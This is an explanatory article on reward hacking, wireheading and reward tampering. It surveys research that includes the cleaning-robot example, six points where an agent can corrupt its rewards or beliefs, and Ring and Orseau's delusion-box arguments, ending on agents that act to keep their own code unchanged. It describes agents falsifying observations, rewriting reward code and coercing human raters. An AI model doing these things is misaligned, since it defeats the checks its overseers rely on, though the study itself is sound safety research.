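# Short-circuiting the success signal: reward hacking through corrupted world models and self-models

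## What does it mean to short-circuit a success signal?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. An agent can rarely observe directly whether it has reached its goal, so it relies on a success signal, an internal sign that it is doing well. This signal can be a numerical reward, a belief that it has met the goal, or a grade it gives its own work. An agent short-circuits the success signal when it produces the signal without achieving the success that the signal is supposed to indicate.

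Researchers count short-circuiting a success signal as a form of reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Writers often merge two different cases. In the first, an agent tampers with its measure of success and collects the reward while still correctly believing that the goal is unmet. In the second, the agent's own beliefs become false, so nothing inside it registers the failure any longer. An engineer who could read the agent's beliefs would find a record of the failure only in the first case.

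Short-circuiting a success signal has an older, looser name, wireheading, which AI researchers use for an agent that directly stimulates its own reward or measure of success. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word in a 1969 novella, but the idea goes back to an experiment on rats. The psychologist James Olds was watching a rat move about an open field while it received quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Once the rat could switch on the current itself, it did so energetically and persistently. Olds and Milner reported the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

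The electric current led the rat to repeat an action without food, water or anything else that normally has this effect. The rat need not have believed it was eating, or anything else false about the world. In a machine, the success signal can be short-circuited at several points, and some of these short circuits do involve false beliefs about the world.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates how a machine can go wrong with a fictional office-cleaning robot, an example that later papers took up. The designers want a clean room, but they can only give the robot a reward, a number it computes and tries to maximize. The reward has to be based on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. If the proxy is how little dirt the robot sees, the robot can get the highest reward by closing its eyes.

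Amodei and colleagues trace this to a gap between theory and practice. Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly. But in a real office, the robot can confirm the state of the room only through imperfect perception. In principle, designers could always find a reward, based on actions and observations, that the agent could pursue only by pursuing the true objective. Such a reward often involves long, complicated dependencies over time that make it too hard to use, so designers settle for a partial measure of the objective.

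Suppose the designers score the robot on how tidy it believes the room is. A belief here is just a stored estimate that the robot uses to plan. Some of these estimates belong to its world model, which represents the state of its surroundings and predicts what actions will do. Examples are that there is probably dirt under the desk and that the vacuum cleaner will remove it. Others belong to its self-model, which represents its own state, abilities, progress and correctness. These include which corners the robot has already swept, how often its dirt detector errs, and whether something is covering its lens.

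### From the floor to the score

A chain of stages connects the floor to the reward. The floor reflects light into a camera (the sensor), which produces an image (the observation). The robot uses the image to update its belief about the room, and a scoring program evaluates that belief and outputs the reward. The designers want the robot to change the floor and let that change travel down the chain, but the robot could also break the chain at any stage.

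The robot can alter the room so that the dirt no longer reaches the camera, for example by covering a mess with something it cannot see through, one of the tricks that Amodei and colleagues list. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, cite a real case in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that the object looked grasped. The robot can also tamper with the sensor by sticking a photograph of a clean floor over its own lens, or swap the image on its way from the camera to the rest of the program. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes an abstract version of this last method, Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them.

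Further along, the robot can edit its memory to set the estimate of dirt to zero, or to mark every corner on its list as swept. The second edit corrupts the self-model, which then makes the world model wrong without further interference.

An agent could also tamper with the scoring program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) treats the reward function as something people build, typically a computer program that turns information about the state of the world into a number. An agent that seeks a high number may have an incentive to change the program's source code or its output. The robot could rewrite the program so that a dirty room scores as well as a clean one.

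Last comes the reward itself. The designer has in mind an intended reward for each state of the room, while the robot receives an observed reward, the number that actually arrives. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation as

r = dₛ(ř),

where ř is the reward before any interference, r is the observed reward, and dₛ is whatever distortion the current state s of the world contains. In an honest set-up dₛ changes nothing. If the robot has altered its reward sensor so that it always reports 1, then dₛ(ř) = 1 for every ř, and the condition of the floor has dropped out of the equation.

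These breaks differ in how they affect the robot's beliefs. Changing the scoring program or the final number doesn't alter the robot's estimate of dirt, so it collects its reward while still correctly believing that the room is dirty. Editing the estimate makes that belief false. Interfering with the camera or the image may or may not make it false, often depending on the robot's self-model.

A small calculation makes this concrete. The robot puts the chance that the floor is dirty at 0.9, and then a photograph of a clean floor ends up over its lens. If the self-model registers the photograph, the robot expects to see a clean floor whether or not there is dirt. The image carries no information, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, leaves the estimate at 0.9. If the self-model has no entry for a covered lens, the robot treats the image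 as ordinary evidence. Say that a clean-looking image turns up 10% of the time in a dirty room and 95% of the time in a clean one. The new estimate is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49,

and a second clean image, if the robot takes it as independent of the first, brings the figure down to about 0.09. Nobody has touched the stored belief or the rule for revising it. The belief has gone wrong because one fact about the robot is missing from its self-model, and an accident would have had the same effect as a plan.

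### One part that believes and one that acts

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the environment it acts on, gives a simple picture of how an agent might come to deceive itself. It divides the agent into an epistemic subsystem, whose only job is to form accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing and chooses actions accordingly. According to the paper, an instrumental subsystem that becomes too capable relative to the epistemic one may try to fool it.

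In the cleaning robot, the epistemic subsystem would be the mapping software that estimates where the dirt is. The instrumental subsystem would be the planner, which controls the wheels and camera and is scored on the mapping software's estimate of tidiness. The planner can raise its score by cleaning, or by showing the mapping software only the swept half of the room. The second method doesn't require access to the memory that stores the estimates, because the planner already controls the camera. Mapping software that accounted for the planner's choice of views would discount this one-sided evidence, while cruder software would overestimate tidiness, so the relative strength of the two subsystems matters.

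Demski and Garrabrant introduce this as a "straw" design and say that treating the subsystems as discrete agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic". They add in a footnote that an epistemic subsystem that grows too strong could also lead to bad outcomes. Their lesson does not depend on there being two agents. Once a system optimises an expectation of success and no longer gets direct feedback on what matters, it may create a perverse incentive for its own parts. They see no easy way to ask a part to do a job, rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing the job, without also giving it the whole system's goals.

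A single program can fit that description if one computation estimates the state of the room and another ranks actions by that estimate and can affect the first computation's inputs. Demski and Garrabrant expect more trouble when nobody built these parts on purpose. Machine learning often searches a large space of possible programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds may have internal divisions that nobody planned.

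### Six points of interference

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) describe more formally where an agent can interfere with its own workings. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI is wholly outside its environment, to which it sends actions and from which it receives observations and rewards. They then move parts of the agent into the environment, where its actions can affect them, and draw a causal diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it influences. The designer intends the agent's action to influence only the state of the world at time t, sₜ. The action has six other arrows leaving it, and each is a point where the agent can interfere.

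| Point | What the agent changes | What the cleaning robot would do | Simulated in the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward signal, rₜ | Overwrite the stored score with the highest possible number | Yes, in an existing demonstration |
| 2 | Reward function, Rₜ | Rewrite the scoring program so that everything earns top marks | Yes |
| 3 | Observation, oₜ | Replace incoming images with images of a tidy room | Yes |
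| 4 | Observation function, Oₜ | Alter the camera software so that any room yields a tidy image | Yes |
| 5 | Belief, bₜ | Edit the memory that holds the estimate of dirt | No |
| 6 | Belief-update rule, Bₜ | Replace the updating routine with one that takes any image as proof of tidiness | No |

An agent that can reach one of these points has a reason to use it only if a causal path leads from that point to its reward. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent can gain from changing the reward signal or the reward function, but not from false observations, because they do not feed into the reward.

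Majha and colleagues point out that a real reward always depends on some observation of the state, which can be written as rₜ = Rₜ(oₜ). The agent can therefore increase its reward by interfering with its observations. If o_max is the observation that earns the highest reward, the agent can feed itself o_max continually, or change the observation function so that every state of the world produces o_max, as when a robot closes its eyes.

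Scoring the robot on its beliefs is a response to that problem. Majha and colleagues take the idea from Hibbard, who proposed defining an agent's goals over its model of the external world instead of its raw observations. The reward becomes a function of belief, rₜ = Rₜ(bₜ). As long as the robot updates its beliefs properly, closing its eyes does not make it believe that the dirt has gone, so it gains no reward by doing so. But because reward now depends on belief, the robot has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs. Some belief, b_max, gives the highest reward, and the robot can write b_max into its memory or install an update rule that returns b_max whatever the camera shows. Both are belief tampering, which means altering an agent's beliefs, or the rule that updates them, so that they register success.

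Majha and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is less secure here than for the other points. They call it unclear whether an agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly could push its beliefs in a convenient direction, since the rule is a principled procedure that seems to leave neither room nor incentive to do so. As a counterexample, they describe a perfect Bayesian robot that still keeps its belief at some address in memory and its update rule in some subroutine. If it were sophisticated enough to inspect and modify these while running, it could change either. Exact updating is also rarely feasible with limited computing power, so a real agent would be running an approximation anyway.

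Not every change an agent makes to its own parts is a short-circuit. A robot that wipes its lens alters its observation function, and its designers would want it to. Majha and colleagues define vulnerability to wireheading by comparing the behaviour available to an agent that can alter its own parts with that available to one that cannot. They concede that this definition may wrongly include some changes the designer would welcome, such as improving how the agent gathers data.

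For the simulations they used AIXIjs, a free software platform that runs an approximation of AIXI in small worlds of square tiles, 7 to 20 tiles a side. The agent received a small penalty for moving and a large one for bumping into walls. Stepping onto a dispenser, whose position it did not know at the start, earned it a high reward with a fixed probability. A blue tile let the agent corrupt the measure. In the existing demonstration, which covers point 1, stepping on this tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. Majha and colleagues built variants for points 2, 3 and 4, in which the tile gave every state the maximal reward, made the agent see gold all around it wherever it went, or changed the observation function so that every location looked like one with a dispenser.

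The agents sometimes missed the opportunity because they planned only a limited number of steps ahead. When the experimenters let them plan far enough ahead, they consistently went for the blue tile. This is modest evidence, because the experimenters supplied the means of corruption as a tile to walk onto. The simulations show that a planner will choose to corrupt its measure, but not whether it could find out how. The choice was also hardly in doubt with a prize of 10¹⁶, and Majha and colleagues themselves remark that wireheading is almost by definition the sensible thing for a reinforcement learner to do.

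They simulated neither of the belief cases, so the argument for points 5 and 6 rests on the robot that edits its own memory or code. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) has since tested agents that could reset internal "needs" whose relief earned them reward. The agents learned to solve a key-and-door puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset, and in 71 of 80 without it. However, those needs are inputs to the reward function, not beliefs about the world.

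## How does it differ from specification gaming and reward tampering?

Specification gaming and reward tampering are better-known terms that cover many of the same behaviors as short-circuiting a success signal. Specification gaming means exploiting a flaw in what the reward function rewards, while the function works as written. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes the reward, or with the information that process receives. Researchers often treat both as forms of reward hacking, but disagree about where to draw the line between them and how to classify wireheading. None of their definitions depends on whether the agent still knows the truth.

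### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a standard example of specification gaming, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

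The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movements to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The boat did hit the targets, and the game counted the hits correctly, so the agent needed no false belief to prefer the lagoon. The mistake was using the score as a proxy for racing, so OpenAI's proposed remedies all concern what the agent learns to pursue. The agent could imitate human players, receive human feedback on its behaviour, or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games.

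### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering, and notes that the two may need different fixes. A more accurate reward function would in principle prevent gaming, but it would not stop an agent from bypassing the function. Preventing tampering may require more secure software, hardware and feedback.

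In the 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues also exclude gaming from tampering, and they split tampering in two. An agent tampers with the reward function itself when it breaks a condition the designer relied on, such as that nobody alters the source code or corrupts the feedback that trains the function. At time t the agent observes the reward

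Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function then in force. The designer meant the reward to be R(Sₜ; Θ\*), with the intended settings Θ\*. In their example, the designer wants an agent to push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The reward per diamond and the reward per rock each have a tile on the grid, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything.

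An agent can also distort the reward function's input without changing the function's settings. Everitt and colleagues define this input tampering by the relation between the observation and the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. Some variation in that relation is harmless, as when a robot turns its head, but tampering pushes it beyond the range the designer intended. The relation between the observation and the whole state of the world would be a poor test, because holding a picture in front of the camera doesn't change the fact that the camera shows whatever is in front of it.

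Input tampering fits badly in its category, which excludes gaming, because the reward function is intact and works as written, only on a misleading input. Everitt and colleagues accept this and call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming".

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post that Everitt also co-wrote, draws the boundary differently. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and it lists reward tampering among the problems to overcome in solving it. Designers commonly assume that an agent's actions can't affect the specification of its task. That may hold in a sealed simulation, but in the real world the specification has a physical form, as a program on a computer or preferences in someone's head, and an agent may be able to change it. In a discussion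 of the post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reconciled the two views by distinguishing design from implementation. Capturing the task in a reward function is a design problem, whereas preventing tampering is an implementation problem that would remain even if the design were perfect.

Later papers still use these terms inconsistently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates reward hacking with specification gaming, then lists specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading as three of its six categories. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for what it does once in use.

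### Where wireheading belongs

Majha and colleagues conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two kinds of misalignment, which they define as divergence between the agent's goals and its designer's. They count interference at any of six points as wireheading. A good reason to doubt the conjecture is the "reward-result gap" described by Leike and colleagues, in which an agent with a correct reward function still behaves badly because it explored too little or its training stalled. Such an agent has neither exploited a flaw in the reward function nor corrupted any part of itself. The conjecture could survive this case if misalignment covered only faulty goals, but a trained system may also acquire a goal that differs from its reward.

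In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting make wireheading a subset of reward hacking. Their wording strains against this, since they describe reward hacking as exploiting a measure that works as its designers built it, and wireheading as manipulating the measuring process. Their formal test is sharper. An action counts as task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state of the world:

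O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′).

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and O gives the probability of observation o. Wireheading means choosing an action that fails this test in order to exploit the observation.

Covering the lens may pass this test, depending on how s′ is described. If the description includes whether something covers the lens, the observation depends on s′ alone, and covering the lens counts as a task-focused action. If it leaves the lens out, the same act counts as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues similarly concede that tampering with the reward function cannot be identified from a standard model of an agent and its environment. Someone must first specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function.

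Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, defines wireheading without specifying the measuring device in advance. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some implicit goal, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel that was supposed to track the goal and no longer does so afterwards. A channel is "narrow" if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. He thinks the CoastRunners boat is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game. He would be more inclined to call a similar loop wireheading if an agent found it in a small corner of SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect the running of a whole city. The definition therefore depends on a judgement of scale and on whose goal is at stake. If the designer wanted only a high score, nothing would have gone wrong in either game.

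### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the mechanism aside and compare results. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be the total according to the proxy and J₂ the total according to the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if that set contains policies π and π′ such that

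J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For the boat, π would be finishing the course and π′ would be circling in the lagoon. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy gives a point only for cleaning the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is truly worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is truly worth 2. This proxy is hackable because it ranks the less valuable result higher. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks one clean room above two.

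That holds only if the robot never chooses at random. If it tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, its expected proxy reward and expected true reward are both 0.5. If it always cleans just the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The argument is short if the agent can pick its policy by lottery at the outset. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither function gives every policy the same value. Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. Any policy π then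 has the same value as some mixture π_α under J₁ and some mixture π_β under J₂. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than π under one function and lower under the other, so the pair would be hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies alike. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable under it even if the only reversals involve behaviour that training would never find, so a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking.

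Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking against a baseline instead. They call a reward function a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that some base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like typical human drivers. Rewarding the exact opposite of what the designer wants would also lower the true reward, but it wouldn't count as hacking because that reward function isn't a proxy. The drawback is that what counts as hacking depends on the choice of baseline. For example, an agent that exploits a loophole but still does better than the base policy isn't hacking under this definition.

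Both definitions apply equally to a boat that circles and an agent that edits its own score. Skalse and colleagues regard reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". They point out that if the description of the world recorded the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle rule out all of it. Any tampering it still allowed would then be due to a flaw in the specification.

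### Four cases compared

| Case | What the agent alters | Does the reward function still work as written? | Do the agent's beliefs stay true? | What kind of repair would help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles for points | Only its route through the game | Yes | Yes | Reward finishing the race, or learn the goal from people |
| Agent edits its reward code | The reward function | No | Yes | Secure the code, or judge plans by the reward function now in force |
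| Agent covers its camera | The input to the reward function | Yes, on a misleading image | Only if the agent takes the cover into account | Secure the camera, or base the reward on beliefs or a longer history |
| Agent overwrites its belief | The stored belief that the reward function reads | Yes, on a false belief | No | Secure the memory, or judge plans by the present world model |

If we classify failures by whether the reward function still works as written, the boat and the agent that overwrites its belief fall in one group and the code editor in another. But the two failures in the first group need different repairs. A reward for finishing would have fixed the boat's behaviour, but even a perfect description of a clean room does not help if the robot can rewrite the belief that the description applies to. One reader of Armstrong's post asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading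 from other reward hacking, since a reward that matched the real goal would fix all of it. Another replied that different failures might need different mitigations, and the table supports this.

The code editor is no longer purely hypothetical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models, after training on increasingly gameable tasks, rewrote their own reward function less than 1% of the time.

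In the camera case, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering it deprives the agent of information it needs to act, which Everitt and colleagues expect to weaken the incentive to cover it. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see the room.

Altering a belief store doesn't always make the agent believe something false. Everitt and colleagues point out that two world models may encode the same belief differently. One might store 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first encoding would misread the second. An agent that is 90% sure the room is dirty could therefore switch to the second encoding and collect the reward for a clean room, while its planning, which uses the new encoding, still treats the room as dirty. An engineer who inspected only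 the stored numbers could not tell whether the agent now believed the room was clean or had only caused its reward function to misread its belief.

### Borderline cases

Armstrong tests his definition on an imaginary AI whose task is to increase air pressure. He readily calls it wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, modifies the wire that feeds the counter, or seizes the world's barometers and makes them show high pressure. He also calls it wireheading if the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. But if the AI fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, he calls this an alignment failure, not wireheading, because the AI has changed the world on the same scale as its goal.

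The domes are the hardest of these to classify. Every barometer correctly measures the pressure around it and the reward function works as written, which suggests specification gaming. But the readings no longer track the atmosphere, so by Everitt and colleagues' definition the AI has tampered with the inputs. The AI need not be mistaken about the weather. Armstrong imagines the domes growing until they merge into one around the planet, which he would no longer call wireheading. He concludes that there must be ambiguous cases in between. A commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. If so, ambiguous cases may be rare in practice, but that doesn't settle how to classify the small domes.

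A bug in some versions of Super Mario also blurs the line between specification gaming and reward tampering. Certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could set its own score using only the controller. Leike and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues classify this as tampering, but Krakovna and colleagues treat exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) puts bugs and other gaps in the environment in a separate category from flawed rewards, because the remedy is to fix the environment. It also concedes that the boundary between the two categories is fuzzy.

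The same difficulty arises when a person supplies the reward. Amodei and colleagues worried that an agent might coerce or harm a human in the reward loop, and Armstrong counts threatening the humans who decide the reward as clear wireheading. Everitt and colleagues would call such coercion tampering with the reward function if the humans' feedback trains that function. Gentler influence is harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easy to reach. They see no clear distinction between satisfying users' preferences and making those preferences easier to satisfy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* counts sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, as specification gaming, although flattery also influences the person who judges the answer.

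A human evaluator can also be deceived, as happened with the robotic gripper that blocked the camera's view. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate feedback, and so to a badly specified reward, but it also fits the definition of input tampering, since the image no longer showed what mattered for the task. A second camera angle might have helped, but securing the reward code would not have, because the code correctly processed a mistaken judgement.

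## Why would a reward-maximising agent choose to feed itself false observations?

The robotic gripper that fooled its evaluators need not have planned to do so, because training rewarded a movement that happened to look right. An agent that plans ahead could falsify its own observations on purpose because it calculated that doing so would increase its reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined four kinds of agent and argued that three would do this. According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that the idealised agent AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

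### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the world outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment contains the things a designer would normally care about, such as the room and its dirt. Between the inner environment and the agent sits the delusion box, which applies a function d to each observation before the agent receives it:

o = d(oₑ).

Here oₑ is the observation that the inner environment sends, and o is the one that reaches the agent. The agent itself writes d. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action such as turning a wheel. At the start, the box runs a program that leaves observations unchanged.

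The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have these two parts, and P(DB) is its credence that its environment contains a delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their argument requires. Like the blue tile in Majha and colleagues' simulations, the box gives the agent a ready-made way to tamper.

To choose an action, the agent estimates the value of each history h, meaning the sequence of actions and observations so far:

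v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o).

The utility u(h) is the agent's own rating of how well it is doing at that step, and w is the weight it gives to that step. The rest of the formula adds the value of what comes next, assuming the agent takes the best action a, and averages over the possible observations o using the probability ρ the agent assigns to each. The formula doesn't include the actual state of the room, so a false observation contributes as much utility as a true one.

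The four agents share this formula and differ only in their utility and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it weights future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives as part of each observation | Equally, up to a fixed horizon |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal, which can happen only once | Half as much for each further step |
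| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicts correctly | Equally, up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history to which it had assigned a low probability | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead |

### The reinforcement learner's threshold

The reinforcement learner can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Here p is P(DB), and r̄ is the reward per step that the agent expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of not using it.

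If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it receives 1. If the box doesn't exist, the attempt earns at least 0. The value of using the box is therefore at least

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If the agent leaves the box alone, it receives r̄ in a world with a box. In a world without one it cannot receive more than 1. The value of not using the box is therefore at most

p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − r̄).

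The agent will certainly prefer the box once p > 1 − p(1 − r̄). Adding p(1 − r̄) to both sides gives p(2 − r̄) > 1, and so

p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

A longer horizon multiplies both values by the same number of steps, so the threshold does not change. An agent that expects a reward of 0.1 from honest work switches to the box by the time its credence passes about 0.53. For an expected reward of 0.5 the figure is about 0.67, and for 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent doing badly at its task has less to lose, so it needs less evidence to switch to the box.

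These figures are upper limits because both estimates assume that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box, and that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. If honest work earned r̄ in either world, the agent would switch as soon as p exceeded r̄, which is always a lower threshold. The robot might also be able to keep cleaning while it tries to program the box, since each action has two parts. If the attempt did not reduce its reward from cleaning, any credence above zero would be enough.

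In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard notes that the agent can push P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring, so P(DB) would exceed the threshold for any r̄ below 1. He also notes that the argument doesn't depend on AIXI's particular way of forming beliefs, since ρ can be any probability distribution over histories. But he cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau say much the same, and call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. One gap is the assumption that the agent explores enough, since an agent that settled into a routine too early might never discover the box.

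This agent can use the delusion box without being deluded, because it has to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unaltered. It can see that the room is dirty while it collects a reward of 1. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this agent's use of the box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rat, whose action also increased its reward directly. Agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the rat's electrode, so for them he regards the box only as a natural extension of the idea.

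### Agents with goals, predictions and curiosity

Ring and Orseau write the goal-seeker's goal as a test on its observations. Suppose the cleaning robot passes the test when it has seen a clean room three times in a row, and that actually cleaning the room and passing the test takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the robot programs the box to show it three clean rooms, the value of doing so is at least p × 2⁻³, or p/8. The value of the honest route is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The robot prefers the box once

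p > 2³⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁷ = 1/128 ≈ 0.008.

A 1% credence in the box would therefore be enough. In general, if the shortest false history takes n steps and the real route takes k, the threshold is 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With n = 3, the threshold would be 0.5 if the real route took four steps, and the box would offer no advantage if it took three.

The required credence is very low largely because the robot discounts later success so steeply. If success lost 1% of its value with each step instead of 50%, the ten-step robot would need a credence above 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, again assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing.

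Unlike the reinforcement learner, the goal-seeker has to replace the observations themselves, so it cannot see the room while the box is running. It still need not come to believe that the room is clean, because its test depends on its observations rather than its beliefs. If its self-model includes the fact that it wrote the false observations itself, they give it no information about the dirt, just like the photograph over the lens. Its beliefs about the room go out of date, but the false images don't make them more optimistic.

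The prediction-seeker gains from the box because a simple world is easier to predict than a complicated one. Ring and Orseau reason that each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments the agent still considers possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose the agent initially gives a combined probability of 2⁻¹⁰ to all environments that contain a box, and 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to the one it inhabits. About 10 mistakes would then convince it that it has a box, while learning the details of its surroundings could take about 500. Long before then, it could program the box to output only zeros and predict every one correctly.

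The knowledge-seeker has the opposite motive, since it learns most when an observation violates its expectations. Once it knows about the box, it can't learn from its own program's output which of the many environments with a box it is in. Only observations from the inner environment can narrow that down, and using the box would block them. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, which doesn't rule out occasional use. Their argument covers the optimal version of the agent, which already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

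*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that even this depends on the box's programs being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that produced pure noise could surprise the agent forever without giving it any information about the world.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad abilities. Hibbard objects that such an agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas people want to build agents for many purposes. A knowledge-seeking robot, for example, would have no particular reason to clean an office once it had learned what it could from the dirt. Hibbard would instead define an agent's goals over its world model.

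### When the agent's code can change

So far the agent has been safe because we have assumed that nothing in the environment can alter it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that standard AIXI makes the same assumption. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

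Ring and Orseau drop the assumption in the second half of their paper. They place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is stored there. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise.

They compare this survival agent with the reinforcement learner in a simplified world. The code there can only be the learner's original program or a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and makes the box output 0. As before, the box can falsify the reward and let the other information through, including information about the true reward. While the original program is running, it sets the box to output a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward falls to 0. Writing cₜ₋₁ for the code at the previous step and c₀ for the original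 code, we get

rₜ = 1 if and only if cₜ₋₁ = c₀.

The left side is the condition for the reinforcement learner to receive full utility, and the right side is the corresponding condition for the survival agent. Both agents also have the same horizon, so their optimal versions behave identically. Ring and Orseau think that the result holds more widely and that, under reasonable circumstances, a real reinforcement learner with access to a delusion box could behave exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive.

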